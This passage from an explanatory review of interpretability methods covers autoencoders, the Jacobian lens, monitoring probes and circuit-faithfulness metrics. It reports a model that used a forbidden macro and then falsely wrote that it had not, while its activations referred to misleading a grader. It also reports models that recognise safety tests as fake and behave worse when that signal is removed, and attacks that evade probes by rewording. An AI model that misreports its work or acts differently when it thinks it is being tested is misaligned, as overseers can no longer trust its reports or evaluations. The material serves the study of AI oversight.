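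The descriptions also contain many false statements. Given text about a Korean dynasty, the verbaliser might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and that statements recurring at several tokens were more likely to be true. Researchers who later tested the method on Opus 4.6 reported that 64% of statements about themes were true, compared with 28% for named people or things and 24% for other details.

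Those later researchers also trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, starting one from sensible summaries and the other from deliberately false ones. Both reconstructed the activations about equally well (0.70 and 0.68), but only about 8% of the first one's statements were true, and fewer than 1% of the second one's. Anthropic's autoencoders produced a much higher share of true statements, so these figures may not apply to large models. Still, the results show that accurate reconstruction does not guarantee an accurate description.

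### The Jacobian lens

Two months later, Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, a method that needs no second language model. It lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text. *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announced the method on 6 July, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the details.

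To build it, the researchers measured how a tiny change in the activations at one layer would change those at the final layer. They averaged this effect over many positions in 1,000 texts, which gives one table of numbers, *J*, for each layer. They could then read any activation *h* at that layer as follows:

word probabilities = softmax(*W* × norm(*Jh*))

The table *J* converts the activation into the form used at the final layer, and norm rescales the result. *W* is the model's own table for scoring each token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The average removes most of what is specific to one text and keeps an activation's general tendency to lead to a word.

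When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. As it counted, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", along with "thoughts" and "consciousness", none of which appeared in the output. In a model that the team had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

These lists are easy to over-interpret, so the experiments that changed the activations are more convincing. In some safety tests, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", as if the model had recognised the scenario as artificial. Removing those patterns sometimes led the model to behave maliciously where it had previously behaved well. In other experiments, when the researchers suppressed all the patterns that the lens can read, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning.

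In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and many important concepts take several. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model's layers, and in the last few they mainly show the next word. The researchers also found that the lens cannot read most of a model's features. Information could therefore affect the model's behaviour without ever appearing on the list.

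*J-Space*, a post by the AI platform Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, so outsiders can at least try the method.

### Which readers are fast enough

The computation each method needs can be estimated for the same large model, with 70 billion active parameters, 8,000 activations per layer and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

| Method | Extra work to read one token | Compared with the model's own work |
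|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer | 16,000 operations | About 0.00001% |
| Jacobian lens, full word list, one layer | About 1.7 billion operations | About 1.2% |
| Natural language autoencoder, one activation | About 70 trillion operations | About 500 times as much |
| Attribution graph, 50-token prompt | About 5,000 backward passes | Thousands of extra passes |

The figure for the lens covers scoring every word in the vocabulary. An operator who cares about only a few words, such as "trick", could use far fewer operations. Apart from the rescaling step, the lens scores each word as a linear probe would, with a fixed list of 8,000 weights, so watching for one word would take about 16,000 operations. In effect, the lens provides a probe for each word without needing labelled examples to train it, though someone would still have to measure the probe's error rate.

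The autoencoder is much too slow to run on every token. It writes about 500 tokens to describe each activation. At 50 tokens per second, a model produces a 1,000-token reply in 20 seconds. At the same speed, the autoencoder takes 10 seconds to describe one activation and would take almost three hours to describe one for each token of the reply. Running many copies at once would shorten the wait, but it would still take about 500 times as much computing as the reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token in a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens. It would take less computing to run a probe on every token and use the autoencoder only on the few that the probe flags.

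Training an autoencoder also takes a lot of computing. For a Google model with 27 billion parameters, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours.

Anthropic's published examples of the autoencoder in use come from audits before release, including those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. One example appears in the system card for Mythos Preview, the report that Anthropic publishes with a model. After being told to complete a task without macros (a kind of automated shortcut in code), the model used one and added a line stating that it had not. The descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader, which the model never mentioned in its output. The published safety work with the Jacobian lens also consists of tests and audits. No account has surfaced of either method being used to monitor users' conversations live, so for now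 probes are used for that.

Members of the public can try the autoencoders on Neuronpedia, but the default limit is 120 requests an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders*). A 1,000-token reply would use slightly more than half of that hourly allowance. Lin and Chanin also warn users about false descriptions and ask for help designing better tests.

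### Software for reading large models

A probe that takes little compute is still of little use if reading the activations slows the model down. Companies run large models on serving software that processes tokens from many users together and splits each layer across several chips. A monitoring tool has to collect the right activations and match them to the right conversation. Ordinary research libraries avoid this problem by running models in a simpler but much slower way.

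Several recent tools add this ability to fast serving software. All the figures below are the makers' own, and no independent comparison has surfaced.

| Tool | Reported speed | What the test involved |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM-Lens | About 20% slower than the same software without it | 1,000 replies from a 30-billion-parameter model, saving one layer's activations |
| vLLM-Lens | 4 minutes 26 seconds | Three lie-detecting probes on 371 examples, with a trillion-parameter model on 16 chips |
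| Goodfire's system | 14,000 tokens per second on eight chips | Saving one layer's activations from a trillion-parameter model |
| interp-engine | About seven times as fast as a standard research library | Running the Jacobian lens while DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote a reply |

With vLLM-Lens, a reply that normally takes 20 seconds would take about 24. A dedicated monitor may add less delay, because the test saved all the activations for later study. A monitor could compute the score on the chip and keep only one number per token.

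Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations for three billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire reports that this took about six hours on ten machines with eight chips each. The compressed data took up about 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes per token, so saving everything from a busy service would be impractical.

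Goodfire reached 14,000 tokens per second on text it had prepared in advance, which let the model process many tokens at once. In live use, a model has to finish each token before it starts the next, so live monitoring would be slower. Goodfire reports that the same work later let it adjust features in real time while the model was reasoning, but gives no speed for that.

The interp-engine test is closer to live monitoring because the software read the activations while the model was writing. Lin (2026, *Introducing*) released the tool on 31 August and uses it to run Neuronpedia. However, the test compares its speed with that of a research library that was never designed to be fast. A comparison with the same serving software without monitoring would be more useful to an operator, but Lin says only that the speed is "near-production".

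Reading a trillion-parameter model is now mainly an engineering problem, and the reading is not particularly slow. None of these benchmarks measures whether the readings are correct.

### Is detection enough?

The main objection to probes is that they show that information is present in the activations, but not whether or how the model uses it. For example, a probe might be able to read the length of a sentence from a layer even if no later part of the model uses that information. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to find many kinds of information in activations. Barez and colleagues stress that researchers still need to consider carefully what they can conclude from its presence.

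A monitoring probe may learn to detect something that merely correlates with its target. A probe for cyberattacks might respond to words that are common in attack requests instead of to the intention behind them, and an attacker could then evade it by rewording the request. The Gemini results are consistent with this risk, since the selected probe missed 9% of plain attacks and 42% of those rewritten as stories. But the error rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could read the whole text, also rose from 9% to 21%, so part of the difficulty comes from the disguise itself.

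Supporters of probes can reply that an operator often doesn't need to know more. To block instructions for making a nerve agent, an operator has to know whether a reply contains them, but not which attention heads contributed to it. If the monitor catches nearly all such replies and rarely stops harmless ones, a circuit diagram would not change the decision. Operators can measure both rates, and they can hire people to attack the system, as Anthropic did.

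This reply works well when experts can recognise the danger by reading the text, but it is much weaker when the concern is that the model is hiding something. Nobody has a large set of real conversations reliably labelled for whether the model was trying to deceive its users. Researchers can train a model to misbehave and use it to build a probe, but the signal the probe detects may differ in a model that developed the same behaviour on its own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues face the same problem with test awareness. They can show that their measure rises and falls when it should, but they can't check it against what the model represents about its situation, and they advise against reading a score of 20% as a 20% belief.

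Experiments that change the activations fill part of this gap without a full circuit. In one, researchers used the system prompt to tell Opus 4.6 that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user message asked for an odd number. The model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the autoencoder's description and used the difference between the two versions to alter the activations. The model gave odd numbers much more often. This shows that the information about the reward affected the answer, but it doesn't show the steps in between.

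Operators also need to know those steps to fix a fault instead of blocking its effects, or to predict when a monitor will fail. A probe works on the activations of one model, so a new version of the model may need a new probe and new tests. Those tests would reveal a drop in accuracy on the kinds of attack the operator has already collected, but would miss a new kind. Gao's argument for understanding why a safety method works is strongest for these new attacks.

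## Whether explanations can be checked as fast as they are produced

Each of the four views depends on how quickly people can tell a right explanation from a wrong one. Agents already produce explanations easily, but HYVE's experiments often failed to separate a good explanation from a bad one. Labelling every neuron would save little time if someone had to test each label by hand. Sceptics about complete maps doubt that anyone can show that a map leaves out nothing important. Probes avoid much of the problem, but only where operators have labelled examples to test them on.

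### What faster tools would save

Take an invented analysis that needs 10 hours to locate a circuit, 20 to explain it and 10 to check the explanation, or 40 hours in all. If software makes localisation 100 times faster, that stage takes 0.1 hours and the total falls to 30.1. If an agent also explains the circuit 20 times faster, in one hour, the total falls to 11.1. Checking still takes 10 of those hours, or nine-tenths of the time. In general:

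*T* = *L*/*a* + *E*/*b* + *C*/*c*

Here *L*, *E* and *C* are the original hours for locating, explaining and checking, and *a*, *b* and *c* are how many times faster each stage has become. If checking gets no faster, the total can't fall below *C*. In the example, that limits the overall speed-up to four times, however fast the other two stages become. Programmers call this limit Amdahl's law.

The formula assumes that the first explanation is right. Suppose instead that only a share *p* of explanations are right, that the check catches every mistake, and that each failure means explaining and checking again. The total is then:

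*T* = *L*/*a* + (*E*/*b* + *C*/*c*)/*p*

If the fast agent is right half the time, the total doubles to about 22 hours. If it is right less than about 37% of the time, it takes longer overall than a careful researcher who spends 20 hours and is always right. A team could skip the check and finish in 1.1 hours, but half its maps would be wrong and it would not know which ones.

### Measuring a circuit

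Researchers usually check a circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. For the GPT-2 name task, Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness by dividing the circuit's preference for the right name by the full model's preference. Their circuit scored 87%.

Completeness is harder to test. Let *F* be the preference for the right name, *C* the circuit, *M* the whole model, and *K* any group of parts inside the circuit. The measure is:

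incompleteness = |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

If the circuit contains everything that matters, removing a group of its heads, *K*, should reduce the circuit's performance as much as the whole model's. If the whole model's performance drops less, the model has backup parts that the circuit lacks. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible groups *K*, so researchers can test only a selection.

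For minimality, each part *v* needs at least one group *K* for which this difference is large:

|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*C* without *K* and *v*)|

The group matters because of backups such as the one Claude found in Llama's addition circuit.

Barez and colleagues use two simpler measures. Necessity is the share of the model's performance that disappears when researchers switch the circuit off, and sufficiency is the share that remains when they switch off everything else. They say a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in behaviour.

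A circuit's apparent size can depend heavily on whether researchers switch off its connections or test whether it can do the task alone. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how four models represent whether something is alive. Switching off the 20 highest-ranked connections reduced faithfulness to below 0.1 in every model, but the circuits that could do the task alone were often large. Reporting only the first result would make the mechanism look far more compact than it is.

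Scores also need a baseline. In *Query Circuits* (2025), random circuits scored about 0.1 to 0.2 on two question-answering tests, as did the connections left over after removing the circuit, so a score of 0.2 on those tests is no evidence that a circuit does anything. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing every circuit with same-sized random sets of parts.

### What replaces the missing parts

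A researcher switches off a part of the network by replacing its activation with another value, usually zero, the part's average activation, or its activation on another prompt. Using zero removes everything the part was sending, while the other two remove only what varies between prompts.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and selected 12 neurons in a small Qwen model. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The reduction also carried over to rephrased and new questions. A researcher could easily have concluded that the neurons store facts about capitals.

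But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, the preference barely changed. The activations were almost constant across questions. The model needed the signal to answer well, but the experiment gave no evidence that the signal carried information about a particular city.

The score of the published GPT-2 circuit is just as sensitive to the test method. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the circuit with three changes: switching off connections instead of whole heads, using activations from other prompts instead of averages, and making the replacement at every token position. Depending on the combination, the original score of 87% could rise above 100% or fall below zero. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had used the same method.

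The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's preferences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Averaging the preferences first gives 2.25/2.5, or 90%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt (75% and 150%) and then averaging gives 112.5%. On the real circuit, the second method also gave much higher scores, and the results varied widely between prompts.

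Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of replacement values partly defines the task. If a researcher wants to know how GPT-2 predicts that the next word is a name, zeros are appropriate, because averages over similar sentences would preserve that prediction. If the question is how the model predicts one name rather than another, averages are better. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the reader knows how it was measured.

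### Causal scrubbing

Most patching experiments show that changing a part changes the answer. In causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, researchers instead make all the changes that should not matter if their explanation is right, and measure how much of the behaviour survives. Suppose they think that one group of features in the Dallas example carries only the name of the state. They would proceed roughly as follows:

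1. Find prompts that the explanation treats as equivalent at that point, such as one about Houston.
2. Replace the group's activations with those from the Houston prompt. The model should still answer "Austin".
3. Replace everything that the explanation treats as irrelevant with activations from unrelated prompts.
4. Do the same for whatever feeds into the group, back to the start of the text, and repeat over many prompts.

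If the features also carried something specific to Dallas that the model used, performance would fall. Causal scrubbing therefore tests what the explanation claims about each part, whereas a faithfulness score tests only whether the list of parts is adequate.

The full test can require enormous computation because it treats each path through the network separately. In one block of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip them all, then go through the MLP or skip it, which gives 26 options. Over 12 blocks, that makes 26¹² paths, or about 10¹⁷, before counting token positions. Miller and colleagues say that the exponential growth in paths often makes this kind of test intractable, and they left it out of their experiments.

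In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao claims that every existing technique scores zero on strict tests. He doesn't list the tests, so the claim is an experienced researcher's judgement rather than a measurement others can inspect. He says his own team's sparse circuits passed a test that is weaker than full causal scrubbing. He also thinks researchers have little incentive to use stricter tests, because a better-tested circuit may look no more impressive in a paper than an older one. But he finds the zeros somewhat encouraging, because they leave plenty of room to measure progress.

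### Different circuits that pass the same test

More than one circuit can pass the same demanding test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and could interpret each as a set of logic gates in 536 ways on average, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

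The median number of explanations rose with network size, from 38 for networks with two neurons per layer to 910,000 for those with five, even though the team left out the larger circuits. However, networks trained on more tasks at once, up to four, had fewer explanations. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, so their circuits may be less ambiguous than a toy network's.

There is evidence of the same problem in GPT-2. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found one circuit for the name task, then searched for another with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. The circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96. With everything else set to zero, each circuit chose the right name on every test prompt.

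One result from Chen and colleagues makes it doubtful that the model contains two independent mechanisms. When they switched off only the first circuit, 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections were still active, but the model chose the right name only 46% of the time, about as often as by guessing. The 96 connections the two circuits share may be important, or the rest of the network may interfere. Either way, a circuit that works alone does not necessarily work as a backup inside the full model.

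In a demonstration by Goodfire, a large Qwen model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but often answered "Simba" when researchers removed 18 neurons. Yavuz built similar riddles for three smaller models, selected 12 neurons for each riddle, and tested all 4,096 possible subsets. Changing all 12 neurons made the model prefer the wrong answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, changing either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough. Goodfire's 18 neurons may all matter, but the demonstration doesn't show how many the model needs.

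*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) presents a more reassuring view, that circuits may look different but carry out the same computation. If a model has several redundant connections, a pruning program keeps only some of them, and small differences between prompts can affect which ones. Researchers could then agree on the explanation even if they disagree about which parts belong to the circuit.

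Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested how much an explanation depends on the analyst's choices, using 15,840 combinations of settings for the GPT-2 name task, all taken from published software. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers contributed most and how large the circuit was, in a form a company might file under the EU's AI Act. About half the combinations produced a circuit, and two of those chosen at random led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late ones.

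Standardising the measure of circuit quality, the most influential setting, reduced disagreement only to 59%. Much of the remaining disagreement came from circuit size. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, 27% of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38% for random circuits. The methods had therefore found something real, but not reliably enough for two analysts to expect the same answer. The circuits also agreed in function hardly more than chance would predict, which counts against the reassuring view for this task. The study covers one small model and one behaviour, so the rates could be quite different for others.

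### Agents that may already know the answer

One way to check an AI agent's explanation is to compare it with that of human experts. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, using six published circuit analyses, including the GPT-2 name circuit. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the list of components and 20 prompts. The agent ran experiments on each component, described it, and sorted the components into groups. A second language model, GPT-5, then matched the agent's descriptions to those in the original papers.

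The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in one attempt. The team then asked Claude what it knew about the GPT-2 circuit, without letting it run any experiments. Claude listed specific heads and their roles from memory, though it had never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of knowing the circuit.

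To find out how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with shuffled copies. Performance changed little until shuffled data made up more than about 70% of the mixture, then dropped sharply. An agent that was only reciting from memory would not have been affected, so this one was using at least some of the evidence. But its steady performance at lower noise levels could reflect either memory or an ability to interpret noisy data correctly.

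The human answers were not always a reliable standard either. Earlier researchers had described one head in the model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. On 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that described this head more accurately could receive a lower score as a result.

*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) proposes evaluating interpretability research by running the code as well as reading the write-up, which should catch results that the code does not support. But in ten of its tasks, agents replicate well-known circuits, so their memory of those circuits could help them too.

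Haklay and colleagues suggest a check that uses no human explanations. They swap the weights of two attention heads and measure how much the model's predictions change. The change should be small if the heads do the same job, so a good grouping puts interchangeable heads together. On a scale from −1 to 1, the experts' groups for the GPT-2 name task scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28. The check can show that heads belong together, but the group's label could still be completely wrong.

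### Networks with known circuits

Researchers can avoid disputes over the right answer by building a network whose circuit they already know. Tracr compiles short programs into transformers, and InterpBench is a set of more natural-looking networks, like those used to test HYVE. Software can then grade any number of explanations of where the circuit lies, using little time or computing power.

Even here, which connections belong in the circuit depends on how they are tested. In a Tracr model that does the same letter-x task as the HYVE example, one connection carries only each token's position, which is the same on every prompt. Replacing its activation with one from another prompt changes nothing, so the connection appears unnecessary, but replacing it with zero breaks the calculation. Conmy and colleagues had counted the connection as part of the circuit, which helps explain why ACDC did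 badly when it used activations from other prompts. When Miller and colleagues matched the reference circuit to the replacement method, all three programs they tested recovered it perfectly.

A perfect score on a compiled network is also weak evidence that a method will work on a trained one, which may have redundant parts and no single correct circuit. *MIB* partly addresses this by scoring methods on trained models, and it rewards circuits that preserve performance with few parts. Chen and colleagues object that both kinds of benchmark favour a single, compact answer. If several circuits are equally good, a method could score poorly on a Tracr model for finding a valid alternative, and could score well on *MIB* with a small circuit that is no closer to how the model normally works.

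Barez and colleagues want researchers to report five things together: whether importance scores match the effects of real interventions, how much of the behaviour the circuit covers, how stable the result is, whether the parts are necessary and sufficient, and whether the explanation helps people. Reporting stability would have exposed many of the disagreements that Mahale found. But Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the full set of tests may require too many resources for large studies, that the thresholds for passing may be arbitrary, and that testing whether an explanation helps people requires slow and subjective work with human volunteers.

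### Which checks run without people

| Check | Can software run it alone? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity and sufficiency, compared with random parts | Yes | Whether the descriptions of the parts are right |
| Testing every subset of a group | Yes, for small groups | How the group interacts with the rest of the model |
| Repeating the analysis with other prompts and settings | Yes | Which answer to believe if the results differ |
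| Swapping attention heads | Yes | Whether a group's label is right |
| Causal scrubbing | Yes, once someone has stated the explanation precisely | Anything that the chosen prompts don't test |
| Comparison with a known circuit | Yes | Whether the method works on ordinary models |
| Usefulness to people | No | Whether the explanation is true |

Most checks on a circuit's list of parts can run without people, but many don't test the descriptions of what those parts do. Computing time also limits the checks, since testing every subset takes 4,096 runs for 12 neurons, about a million for 20, and about a billion for 30.

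For the last check in the table, Barez and colleagues propose asking people to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, with and without the explanation:

usefulness = share correct with the explanation − share correct without it

If people predict 60% of answers correctly on their own and 75% with the explanation, the explanation's usefulness is 0.15. A language model could make the predictions instead, but someone would first have to show that it uses explanations as people do. In the invented example, if software did eight of the ten hours of checking almost instantly, the total would fall from 11.1 hours to 3.1. It is unknown how many of those hours software could actually take over.

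### Alarms and scientific claims

The amount of checking also depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone with a practical goal may not need a unique explanation, as long as the one they have predicts or controls the model well enough. Two different circuits could both give good warning of the same harmful behaviour. An operator would choose between them by measuring how many attacks each missed and how many innocent users each stopped.

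Software can quickly measure how often an alarm stops harmless requests and how often it misses attacks, if it has labelled examples. To be 95% confident that the alarm stops fewer than one harmless request in 1,000, an operator needs to test it on about 3,000 representative harmless requests and get no false alarms. Measuring missed attacks is harder, because the test attacks have to resemble the ones people will try later.

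A scientist who claims that a model chooses a name by a particular method has more to prove. A high score shows that the explanation is consistent with the tests, but a different explanation might score just as well. The scientist has to say which prompts and replacement activations the claim covers, compare it with other plausible explanations, and find an experiment for which the explanations predict different results. The standard is even higher for a claim that a model has no mechanism for deceiving its users.
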